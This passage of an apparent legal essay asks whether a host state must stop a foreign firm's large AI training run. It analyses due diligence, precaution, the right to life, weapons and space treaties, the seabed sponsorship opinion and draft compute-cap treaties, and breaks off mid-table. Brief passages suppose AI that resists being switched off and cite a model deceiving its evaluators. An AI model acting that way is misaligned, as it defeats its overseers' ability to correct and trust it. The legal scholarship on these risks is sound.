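Ridings's history of due diligence helps explain why both sides can cite good authority. In her 2025 talk, she said that the Court in *Corfu Channel* appeared to think due diligence had become a specific duty about the use of territory. In the later twentieth century, courts increasingly used it as a standard attached to other obligations, and by the early 2000s most scholars preferred that approach. More recently, states have revived the older form in their statements on cyberspace. McDonald's article thus reflects the prevailing scholarship of its time, while those who argue for a general duty can cite an older judgment and newer state practice.

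A resolution by the Institut de Droit International (2025), a private association of international lawyers, treats due diligence as a standard. One article obliges states to prevent harm to the environment beyond national jurisdiction, and a separate article requires them to exercise due diligence in performing that obligation. Without the first article, the second would have nothing to apply to. The resolution clearly illustrates McDonald's view, although the drafting of one environmental text cannot prove that all of international law works the same way.

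There is also a theoretical reason to treat due diligence as a standard rather than a separate obligation. The Commission deliberately left fault out of the general conditions for responsibility in its 2001 Articles, and Ridings asked whether an obligation of due diligence would reintroduce it "through the back door". If diligence is only an element of certain primary rules, this problem largely disappears, because the Articles always allowed a primary rule to make negligence a condition of breach.

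Oyarzábal observed that most states in the climate proceedings associated due diligence with primary obligations in some way. That fits both readings of due diligence, since a standalone duty would itself be a primary obligation and a standard of conduct is part of one. Several states argued for a broader duty that would extend beyond the environment and have no threshold of significant harm. Oyarzábal wanted the Commission to explain how such a duty would fit with its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which are narrower. He warned that treating the two as the same would reduce due diligence to the law the Commission had already codified.

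His own proposal treats the no-harm rule as the foundation, the prevention principle as its environmental version, and due diligence as the measure of compliance. The environmental version would also require environmental impact assessment.

Under this proposal, if the power plant at H's data center polluted a river that flows into a neighboring country, the prevention principle would apply, and due diligence would determine whether H had done enough. It would not matter whether the chips were training a model or storing photographs. The environmental principle does not cover the training run itself, which leaves only the no-harm rule. Oyarzábal did not say whether a state can breach that foundational rule directly in a field where nobody has yet worked out a more detailed one. If it can, H may have a duty now; otherwise, H has none until states develop an equivalent of the prevention principle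 for AI.

Due diligence may also be a general principle of law, a source of obligation distinct from treaty and custom. In 2026 the Commission adopted its final conclusions on general principles, including one on how to identify those formed within the international legal system. Anyone who makes this argument against H will also have to meet that test.

### The reply from the general-duty side

Supporters of a general duty can accept that due diligence is a standard of conduct and reply that the primary rule McDonald asks for already exists, as either the *Corfu Channel* rule or the no-harm rule. Each side can draw on the 2025 climate opinion, in which the Court called due diligence a standard of conduct, as McDonald would, but also placed the duty to prevent environmental harm within the no-harm principle expressed in *Corfu Channel*.

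In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a February 2026 lecture at Cambridge, Ridings asked whether the Court had thereby allowed for a general customary obligation not to harm the rights and interests of other states. The Court did not say. Including "interests" would matter a great deal, because Heathcote's objection depends on excluding them. The obligation could then cover both the banking collapse and the training run, along with much else that governments now regard as their own business, so a court might well hesitate to accept it.

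The other reply is that if hosts owe nothing until they consent, a firm that wants to avoid the compute limit will look for a state that has not consented. Huber's reasoning in *Island of Palmas* makes this outcome harder to accept, because H's exclusive control of its territory prevents anyone else from inspecting the site. Defenders of the second view can answer that states often have to accept gaps when others stay out of a treaty, and that those states can offer H benefits for joining or restrict its chip supply if it refuses. The danger of a gap is a good reason to negotiate a rule, but it does not prove that the rule already exists.

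The second view is persuasive that carelessness alone is not a breach. Its broader claim, that no general rule could ever apply to a data center, is less convincing. The American statement supports that claim, but *Corfu Channel* is hard to reconcile with it.

### What remains of the duty in each variant

On this view, if both D and H are parties to the AI agreement, whether they must prevent prohibited training depends on its text. A clause requiring each party to prevent such training on its territory would imply a standard of due diligence, even if it did not use that term. A clause that only forbade the parties to carry out the training themselves probably would not. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the Court reasoned that states obliged to prevent genocide must also be forbidden to commit it, since the opposite would be absurd. The reverse inference is weaker, because a state can agree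 not to do something without agreeing to stop others from doing it.

The other parties could still argue that H's promise implies a duty to police firms, because a limit that any company can avoid by renting chips would achieve little. McDonald leaves room for this argument by allowing for duties that follow by necessary implication. The argument would be stronger if the agreement defined prohibited training by its size, regardless of who carried it out, and weaker if the negotiators had considered a duty on hosts and dropped it.

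If only D has joined the agreement, H has no duty under it, even if H's ministers know about the training run and welcome the income. H may have accepted a relevant duty elsewhere. For example, it might have promised the country that supplies its chips to report every customer who rents more than 10,000 of them. H would then owe that country the report, but would still have no duty to the parties to the AI agreement to stop the training.

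In this variant, the view is harder to defend if D's government ordered the run to get around its own promise and H knew, because D was then using H's territory to violate the other parties' rights. The strictest version would still clear H, because it requires a rule that H has specifically accepted. McDonald's version does not clearly do so, because he treated the Corfu Channel rule as one of the sources of Albania's duty.

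If neither state has joined the agreement, H has no duty to stop the run, report it or answer letters about it. Other governments may ask H for help, and H may give it as a matter of policy without admitting that it had to.

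## The view that extreme risk creates the duty

On the third view, H may have to act even if it has signed nothing, provided the danger on its territory is grave enough. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argued that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They based the duty to protect people on the human right to life, and used the precautionary principle to argue that a state must not wait for proof of a danger before it acts.

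### From an uncertain danger to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues argued that nobody can rule out extinction, because a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never intended and resist being switched off. They did not claim that extinction is likely, but they thought people might get only one chance to prevent it. They cited a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is older than ChatGPT, so it is dated evidence of what researchers believe now.

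Next, Druzin and colleagues sorted risks by how far scientists agree about them. Scientists may agree that a risk exists, accept that it is possible but be unable to say how likely it is, or disagree about whether there is a threat at all. The paper's example of the third kind is human extinction caused by AI, so a state that acted only on scientific consensus would do nothing about it.

The precautionary principle is meant for such situations. Under its best-known wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. Vanuatu's ambassador gave the reasoning in the 1991 climate negotiations: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues argued that the principle is no longer only about the environment, since states have written it into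 treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and world trade rules let governments take provisional food safety measures when the evidence is insufficient. They added that the early environmental declarations were largely about protecting human life.

A principle that only permits action would not make H responsible for doing nothing. Some of the case law is only about permission, such as World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings that let governments rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion when they restrict a product. To argue that precaution is mandatory, Druzin and colleagues relied on the word "shall" in the Rio Declaration, on European Union judgments that require authorities to act, and on Judge Cançado Trindade of the International Court of Justice, who thought that precaution could amount to an obligation. They also favored making developers prove that a model is safe before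 they sell it, but conceded that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The Court had declined to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills*.

The other half of the argument is the right to life, which appears in a 1966 UN treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and in regional treaties. Druzin and colleagues regard it as customary law too, which would make it binding on every state. It forbids a state's own agents to take life arbitrarily, and it also obliges the state to protect people from others, including private firms. According to the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and can violate the right even if nobody dies. The Committee has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental threats. The European Court of Human Rights has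 required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, such as a waste site or a reservoir close to people's homes.

Druzin and colleagues concluded that states must do much the same for AI. They must keep assessing the risk, pass laws that deter threats to life, and supervise public and private developers. The article leaves the specific form of regulation to later work.

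Some of the authorities Druzin and colleagues rely on are weaker than they suggest. They cited *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about rising seas, because the Human Rights Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland*, people living near a nuclear power station lost at the European Court because they could not show a specific, grave and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues thought such a strict test would make human rights law much less useful against grave but uncertain risks. Courts interpret human rights so as to make them effective, but that does not settle how much uncertainty they will accept.

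### Precaution as part of due diligence

International courts have given precaution a more modest role, as one element of due diligence. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. As Druzin and colleagues recounted, the chamber held that a sponsoring state must take precautions even when evidence of an activity's effects is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The full Tribunal took the same approach in its 2024 climate opinion. It held that states must act against marine pollution from greenhouse gases even without scientific certainty, and that precaution is part of the diligence they owe.

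The International Court of Justice adopted the 2011 wording in paragraph 294 of its climate opinion, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). Under that wording, a state that disregards plausible indications of a risk does not meet its obligation of due diligence. The neighboring paragraphs are more guarded. In paragraph 293, the Court held that states are *required* to act on reliable scientific evidence of a risk, but when the science is uncertain, it held only that they *should* not delay. In paragraph 295, the Court added that diligence includes procedural steps as well as substantive measures. Overall, the Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules.

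In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, Brunnée considered it significant that the Court had made precaution an integral part of due diligence. If the same standard applied to AI, H could not defend itself by saying it was waiting for proof. But a duty not to disregard a risk is much weaker than a duty to forbid the activity. H might comply by obtaining the firm's safety tests, having specialists review them, and deciding on reasonable grounds to let the training run continue.

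Brunnée was also one of the two rapporteurs for the 2025 resolution of the Institut de Droit International, which defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a "low probability of disastrous impacts", including long-term ones. Under the resolution, when there are plausible indications that a proposed activity may cause harm, the state must ensure that the risk is assessed before permitting the activity. A state that becomes aware of a risk from an existing activity must notify all other states.

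By analogy, H would have to examine the firm's plans before day 1 and warn other governments if it discovered a danger later. However, the resolution covers only the natural environment beyond national jurisdiction.

In all these texts, states already had a duty to protect the environment, and precaution determined how early they had to act. No equivalent duty exists for AI, so the argument relies heavily on the right to life.

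### Regulating AI and stopping one run

Even if H must regulate AI in general, it would not necessarily have to stop this firm's run. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes a state's duty to have suitable laws and supervision from its duty to take specific action when particular people are in danger. The test for the second duty comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a 1998 case about police who had failed to stop a killer. That duty arises only if the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life.

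If H had no law on large data centers and no one to supervise them, it could be in breach of the duty to regulate even before the firm placed its order, and would still be in breach if the firm then went elsewhere. If H had a sound licensing law and the firm evaded it through five shell companies, H would probably have met that duty even though the run took place. To hold H responsible for failing to stop this run, a complainant would have to rely on the duty to take specific action, and the *Osman* test for that duty is hard to meet. On day 58 the model is unfinished, and nobody can identify a person whose life is in immediate danger.

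A better precedent for the complainant is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), one of the cases Druzin and colleagues relied on. An expert report had warned the authorities that methane might explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. They did not fix the problem, and nearly two years later an explosion killed 39 people living nearby. A letter to H on day 20 with evidence that this model was dangerous would resemble the expert report. The cases would still differ, because engineers understood methane well and knew who lived beside the tip.

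Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, suggested that courts could judge a state's climate efforts as a whole, using indicators such as whether the state assesses risks and carries out its own plans. If the state repeatedly failed on these indicators, courts would presume poor diligence unless the state could rebut the presumption. Under this approach, failing to catch one prohibited training run would not establish a breach, but having no licensing or risk assessment and leaving several warnings unanswered might. The method suits climate change because the danger comes from the sum of many emissions. It suits AI less well if a single training run could be catastrophic, since a good record elsewhere would not make that run safer.

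The duty would also depend on how dangerous the run was, not on whether it exceeded the compute limit. A run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations might be just as dangerous as one of 1.6 × 10²⁶, and H would then owe the same care. The limit could still be evidence against H, even if H had never accepted it, because the International Court of Justice considers both binding and non-binding international standards when it decides what diligence requires. H would struggle to argue that the run was unremarkable if many governments had banned runs of that size as too dangerous.

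### The disputed status of the principle

Druzin and colleagues acknowledged that some legal authority is against them. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the WTO's Appellate Body considered that the precautionary principle had yet to be authoritatively formulated, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel in 2006 knew of no authoritative decision by an international court that recognized it as general or customary law. In 2011, however, the seabed chamber saw a trend toward customary status, and several leading textbooks support a broad reading. *Environmental Disputes*, a chapter on the International Court of Justice, argues that perceived judicial caution has limited the Court's ability to develop the principle. The 2025 opinion falls short of what Druzin and colleagues need, since a guiding principle does not by itself oblige anybody to regulate AI.

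Supporters of this view would do best to drop the claim that precaution binds states on its own. They could instead base the duty on the right to life and use precaution only to interpret that right, as the Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights already do for environmental threats. A court would still have to extend this reasoning to AI, but it would not have to recognize a new general principle.

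Government practice is harder to reconcile with an existing duty. Druzin and colleagues complained that regulators had dealt with privacy, consumer safety and discrimination while neglecting the risk of extinction, and that California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks. If they are right about the law, almost every state with large data centers has been in breach. They can fairly reply that the right to life covers new dangers without new state practice for each one, but a court would probably hesitate to find so many governments in breach of a duty that few have recognized.

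### Disagreement about the danger

Opponents of regulation point out that the benefits of AI are substantial and certain, while experts disagree about whether it could end humanity. One of them, the law professor John McGinnis, would postpone regulation aimed at that threat until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues replied that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, which means choosing the cheapest way to reduce a danger without first having to prove that the benefits exceed the costs. They also cited Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of strong precaution, who accepts a large margin of safety against possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

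The International Court of Justice considers the probability and severity of harm together, and for extinction the result depends almost entirely on the probability. If a training run had one chance in 10,000 of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, far more than in most disasters that states regulate. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be eight lives. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these probabilities. Sunstein's approach does not require a probability estimate, but without a further test it could apply to any imaginable catastrophe.

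The "plausible indications" test is more useful because it requires some evidence. Warnings from prominent scientists that people could lose control of advanced AI may well be plausible indications of a risk from the technology. H could answer that these warnings are not evidence about this run, especially if other firms had already trained models of the same size without incident. Test results showing that the firm's previous model had deceived its evaluators would be much harder for H to dismiss.

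H could also argue that the standard of diligence in the climate opinion does not apply to the risk of extinction by AI. The Court called that standard "stringent" because the risk to the climate was "indisputably established", and the risk of extinction by AI is not. If that argument succeeded, H would owe ordinary diligence, but it still could not choose to remain ignorant, because the Court expected states to actively seek the scientific information they need, as far as they are able.

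### Whether H owes anything to people abroad

Under human rights treaties, a state generally owes duties to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means those on its territory. A foreign victim of a model trained in H would normally be outside H's jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues dealt with this problem in one paragraph, relying on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court. Colombia had requested the opinion out of concern about large construction projects in the Caribbean. The court held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities that originate in its territory or are under its effective control. It reasoned that the state of origin is the one able to stop the activity. Druzin and colleagues thought this holding clearly covered AI development.

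The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Duarte Agostinho* in April 2024. Six young people in Portugal had complained about greenhouse gas emissions from Portugal and 32 other countries. The court held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them, and rejected the complaint against Portugal because they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. It did not accept that control over the sources of emissions was enough to establish jurisdiction, because such a rule would extend the European Convention to people almost anywhere in the world. It noted that the Inter-American Court used a different concept of jurisdiction.

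H's duties to people abroad may therefore depend on which treaties it has joined. Under the Inter-American approach, H's control over the data center could bring foreign victims within its jurisdiction if the training harmed them, but under the European approach it probably would not. The Human Rights Committee's position is closer to the Inter-American Court's, because it expects states to address activities on their territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life abroad. H could still dispute whether the impact was direct if someone else had to misuse the finished model first.

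The International Court of Justice left the question open in 2025 but emphasized that human rights treaties and customary law differ in scope. Since Druzin and colleagues regard the right to life as customary, they could argue that the treaties' limits on jurisdiction do not apply to the customary right. An African court may also address the issue. IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026) reports that a request for another climate opinion was pending there in August 2026.

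Jurisdiction is hardly an obstacle in the case of extinction, because everyone in H would die too, and H undoubtedly owes its own residents protection under the treaties it has joined. A resident could bring a complaint without showing that H owed anything to foreigners. Jurisdiction matters for a smaller disaster that happens only in other countries, for example if criminals used the model to shut down a foreign hospital system. H could foresee such an attack more easily than extinction, but is less certain to owe the victims any duty under human rights law.

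## The view that the duty must be written into an AI agreement

Suppose an official in H reads the warning letter on day 20 and wants to do the right thing. Customary law may require H to take reasonable care, but it does not specify how many operations make a training run prohibited, which body H must notify or how soon H must stop the chips. On the fourth view, only a treaty can settle these points, and nobody can fairly hold H responsible for getting them wrong until H has accepted one.

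As in the second view, H has no duty until a specific rule applies, but supporters of this view care a good deal about how states word that rule. People who think the Corfu Channel rule covers data centers but is too vague to decide real cases can hold a more moderate version.

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) argued that industry self-restraint would not preserve bans on the most dangerous kinds of AI, and proposed an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he expected most AI rules to depend on states for enforcement, which is a reason to address the rule to states. An agency could set a compute limit and send inspectors to H if H agreed, but it would have no police there, and only H could order the data center to stop.

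### How existing texts put a duty on hosts

States have written duties about private conduct into several weapons treaties, a space treaty and a Security Council resolution. They differ on whether the duty covers foreigners on a state's territory and on whether it demands efforts or a result:

| Text | What the state must do | Foreigners on its territory | Efforts or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, article VII | Adopt necessary measures, including criminal law | Covered | A result as to having the law; less clear for preventing the activity |
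| Nuclear test ban treaty, article III | Take any necessary measures to prohibit the activity | Covered | Mostly efforts, though article I comes closer to a result |
| Biological Weapons Convention, article IV | Take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the activity | Covered | Mostly efforts |
| Outer Space Treaty, article VI | Answer for national activities, and authorize and supervise private ones | Unclear | Closest to a result |
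| Security Council resolution 1540 | Adopt and enforce effective laws and controls | Covered, unless they act under a state's lawful authority | A result as to having laws; efforts in enforcing them |

The OPCW, the international organization in The Hague that administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduces the convention's clause in *Article VII*. Each party must prohibit people and companies "anywhere on its territory" from doing what the convention forbids the party itself to do, and must make it a crime. It must also not permit such activity in any place under its control. It must extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but only to natural persons, not companies.

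If an AI agreement copied this article, H would have to prohibit the firm's run even though the firm is foreign. D would have to apply its criminal law to any of its citizens who helped with the run in H, but the nationality rule would not require D to apply that law to the firm. The agreement would therefore rely mainly on the territorial duty when a company trains abroad.

According to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), every party to the convention must have criminal legislation and a national authority, but each can decide what is necessary to meet certain other obligations, based on factors such as its security situation and the state of its chemical industry. If an AI agreement had similar wording, H could argue that a country with one rented site needs fewer inspectors than a country with hundreds.

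Even the fixed parts can take a long time to implement. The convention entered into force in 1997, but the OPCW (2024) reports that while 192 parties (99%) had a national authority, only 140 (73%) had a full legal basis for issuing regulations, and only 131 had fully extended their criminal law to nationals abroad. A country can therefore have an office to receive H's letter but lack the legal power to act on it.

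The nuclear test ban treaty, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), has similar wording. Article III requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit people and companies on its territory from carrying out nuclear explosions. Article I is stricter, because each party undertakes "to prohibit and prevent" any such explosion at any place under its jurisdiction or control. A state can prohibit explosions by passing a law, but an undertaking to prevent them sounds like a guarantee that none will happen. The word "prevent" alone probably does not create that guarantee, because the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct.

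The test ban treaty also shows the risk of relying on treaties. It opened for signature in September 1996 and was still not in force in April 2026, because all 44 listed states must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. If an AI agreement had a similar condition, H might ratify it promptly and still go decades without a duty to prevent a training run. In the meantime, H would at most have to avoid defeating the agreement's purpose.

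Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The article does not mention foreigners or companies, but it has no nationality condition, so it covers anyone working in a laboratory on the party's territory. The phrase "necessary measures" suggests that the duty is to make an effort, although a party that had passed no law would find it hard to argue that it had made one.

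Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. It also requires "the appropriate State Party" to authorize and continually supervise private activities. This goes well beyond the ordinary rule that a company's conduct is not the state's own. But the treaty defines neither phrase. If an AI agreement used the same words, D could argue that the training run was H's national activity because the chips were in H, and H could argue that it was D's because the firm's managers were in D.

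Article VII of the same treaty avoids this problem by naming the territory. A state from whose territory or facility an object is launched is liable for damage the object causes to another party, even if a foreign company built and launched it. The article does not mention fault or knowledge, so it is a precedent for holding a host state liable without proof of carelessness, although only if there is damage. A similar rule for AI would put a heavy burden on the host because, unlike a rocket that comes down once, a trained model can be copied and run anywhere for years.

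The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires all states, whatever treaties they have joined, to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also maintain controls on exports, financing and related materials. The Council defined a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state, with no condition about nationality. This definition would leave a gap in an AI version. If D had licensed the firm's run, H could argue that the firm was acting under D's lawful authority and was therefore not a non-state actor.

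Supporters of the fourth view can argue from these texts that if a general duty already obliged states to control private conduct of this kind, diplomats would hardly have needed to spend years negotiating clauses about it. The argument is fair when applied to an AI agreement that mentions only the parties' own training. It is weaker against the Corfu Channel rule, because states often write an existing duty into a treaty to make it more precise or to add inspections.

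### What "responsibility to ensure" means

The fullest judicial account of such a clause comes from deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if a state party sponsors it. In 2008 Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a company to explore for minerals. Nauru had assumed it could limit its financial exposure, but in 2010 it told the International Seabed Authority, which manages mining there, that a developing country could face "losing more than it actually has" if something went wrong. The Authority's Council did not adopt Nauru's specific questions, but it put three more general ones to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

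The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). The opinion is advisory, so it does not bind states as a judgment would, but the judges were unanimous. ASIL's *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber* notes that the Tribunal's earlier cases had produced many separate and dissenting opinions.

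The main issue was the meaning of sponsoring states' "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors comply with the convention. The chamber held that this is an obligation of conduct, which a sponsor can meet even if its contractor breaks the rules, although the phrase sounds like a guarantee in everyday English. The judges found support in the French and Spanish texts, where the verbs *veiller à* and *velar* convey watching over something more clearly than "ensure" does.

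The chamber also explained that treaties use such wording as a middle course. It would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by anyone under its jurisdiction, but equally unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not the state's own, because the state would then be liable for nothing. The duty to ensure also deals with the fact that a treaty does not by itself bind a mining company. The sponsoring state has to turn the treaty's requirements into domestic law that the company must obey.

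How much a sponsor must do depends on the risk. The chamber thought prospecting was generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than commercial extraction, so the standard becomes stricter at each stage. The standard can also rise as scientific knowledge improves, so by analogy an inspection routine H designed for last year's models might not be enough for this year's.

Sponsors also have what the chamber called direct obligations, which they must meet themselves, not just impose on the contractor. These include assisting the Authority, applying a precautionary approach and ensuring that victims of pollution can seek compensation in the sponsor's courts. Meeting these obligations helps a sponsor show that it has been diligent.

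### When a sponsor is excused

Under the convention, a sponsoring state is not liable for damage from its contractor's violation if the state has adopted laws and regulations and taken administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. The state is therefore liable only if its own failure caused the damage.

This can leave victims without full compensation. Suppose that a sponsor does everything required of it, but the contractor breaks the rules, causes $1 billion in damage and has only $100 million. The sponsor is not liable, so the victims lose $900 million. The same can happen if the sponsor was careless but its carelessness did not cause the damage. The chamber saw that the sponsor's liability could not cover these losses and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

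An AI agreement with the same excuse would leave a similar gap. H could have a good licensing law, the firm could evade it, and criminals could later use the model to cause losses far greater than the firm's assets. If the negotiators wanted victims to recover their losses, they would need insurance or a fund as well as a duty on hosts.

### Sponsors of convenience

The Council's questions also raised whether a developing state could meet a lower standard. The chamber held that the general rules on sponsors' responsibilities and liability apply equally to rich and poor states, because the convention has no provision to the contrary. It also reasoned that if poorer states owed less, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in those states, acquire local nationality and obtain sponsorship to face weaker controls. The result would be sponsoring states "of convenience", like the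 flags of convenience under which many merchant ships sail.

The chamber did accept that the precautionary approach may demand more of developed states, because it applies according to each state's capabilities. How much it demands depends on the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the particular state, and a broad label such as "developing" is only a rough guide to these.

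The risk is at least as great for AI, since a firm can move a training run more easily than a mining expedition. If an AI agreement required serious checks only in countries with large data center industries, the firm would have a strong incentive to rent its 50,000 chips elsewhere. It would probably be better to give every host the same minimum duties and offer technical help to those that need it. This is somewhat harder to reconcile with the climate opinion, in which a state's capacity affects the standard of diligence more generally, so the drafters would have to state the minimum expressly.

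The analogy with mining is imperfect because a state chooses to sponsor a mining company, which is linked to it by nationality or control, whereas H may never have made any decision about this firm. In that respect, D is the nearest equivalent to the sponsor. An AI agreement could make H more like a sponsor by requiring H to license each very large training run before it can lawfully begin.

### What AI treaty proposals require of hosts

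Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute, and negotiations to set up an agency to enforce it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, found that they generally favor lower limits than national legislation does. It also noted disagreement over whether to count only a model's initial training or also later improvements, or even the compute spent running it. For H, this could decide whether there was a breach at all, since a training run that stops just below the limit might exceed it if the firm's later improvements count.

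The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that works on the risks of superintelligent AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They treated its numbers as guesses that would need further study, and acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

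Their draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the limit in the worked case. The 50,000 chips in H would reach that figure in just under 14 hours. Each party promises not to conduct such runs and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. Article I also requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders, and both promises cover foreign firms.

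Several duties apply before anyone breaks the limit. Parties must keep every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility declared to the coalition's technical body, and must accept continuous monitoring there. Before any run above 10²² operations starts, they must report it, along with its code, its data and an estimate of its size. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. H's cluster would pass 10²² operations in less than nine minutes, so any serious training on it would need approval.

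The draft also covers a host that learns of a training run too late to prevent it. A party that discovers a run above the designated thresholds, by whatever means, must report it and halt it. This gives the official with the letter a much clearer instruction than anything in customary law.

The draft also helps with the difficulty of proving purpose, which arose with the *Alabama* because her builders' purpose mattered under the 1871 rules. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, anyone who develops AI without authorization and in breach of the training limits "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. H could not defend itself by saying that the firm only wanted to sell a better product.

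The wording is less clear about whether H is responsible if the firm deceives it. "Not permit" suggests that H is in breach only if it at least tolerated the run, while "prevents" could make any run a breach. The duty to report every large run before it starts is the strictest, because as written it applies whatever H knew. If the firm disguised its training as weather forecasting, H would have failed to report it, and neither article I nor article IV has an excuse like the one for sponsors of seabed mining. Real negotiators would have to decide whether they wanted that result.

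They would also have to deal with limits that change. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days. If that happened on day 10 of a lawful training run, H might have to stop a firm it had already given permission, and it would need a domestic law allowing this.

### Commitments as of December 2026

No clauses like these are in force for AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and a group of companies signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in its November 2026 note *What's In A Name?*. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire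 outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments place no duty on a state where the companies rent data centers.

Governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The shared alerts come closest to a host's duty to report, but the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed.

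On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His appeal does not oblige any state to stop a training run. On the strict version of the fourth view, H would therefore have no such duty today, even if it had signed the Paris Call.

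### Hosts that do not join

Under article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. The rule follows from the equality of states. If fifty governments could bind H by agreeing among themselves, they would in effect be legislating for it. Under article 35, H can accept an obligation in a treaty it has not joined, but only if the parties meant to create one for it and H accepts it expressly and in writing. H would therefore not be bound by other states' compute limit just because it had not objected.

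The main limitation of the fourth view is that even a perfectly drafted clause has no effect if the firm rents its chips in a state that has not joined the agreement.

The rule is less of an obstacle if H has joined and D has not. H's promise then covers everyone on its territory, so it must stop the firm even though D never accepted the limit. D has no right under the agreement to insist that its companies be allowed to train in H. Scher and colleagues' draft covers this case. People in non-party states could still rent chips in the parties' data centers, but inspectors would monitor those chips like any others. They added that the parties could ban such rentals altogether if necessary.

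To discourage countries from staying out, the draft starts from a presumption that parties will refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties. This might keep H from acquiring 50,000 chips, but it would not give H a legal duty to stop the run. Refusing sales would also work less well against a country that had stockpiled chips before the agreement or could make its own.

The Security Council could bind nearly every state at once, as it did in 2004. Chatham House, a London policy institute, concluded that states must treat a Council resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice rules otherwise. A resolution on AI training would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. These include the United States and China, whose companies the resolution would affect most, so either government could block it.

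### Three clauses applied to the worked case

An AI agreement could deal with hosts in at least three ways, and the wording would change the outcome for H considerably:

- **A ban on the parties' own training:** "No party shall carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations."
- **A duty to take measures:** "Each party shall adopt and enforce laws and administrative measures reasonably appropriate to prevent anyone from carrying out such a run on its territory."
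- **A guarantee:** "Each party is responsible for any such run on its territory, whoever carries it out and whatever the party did to prevent it."

The guarantee avoids the word "ensure" because, after the seabed opinion, a court would probably read "ensure" as a duty to make efforts. If H is a party, the results are as follows, whether or not D has joined:

| What happens in H | Ban on own training | Duty to take measures | Guarantee |
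|---|---|---|---|
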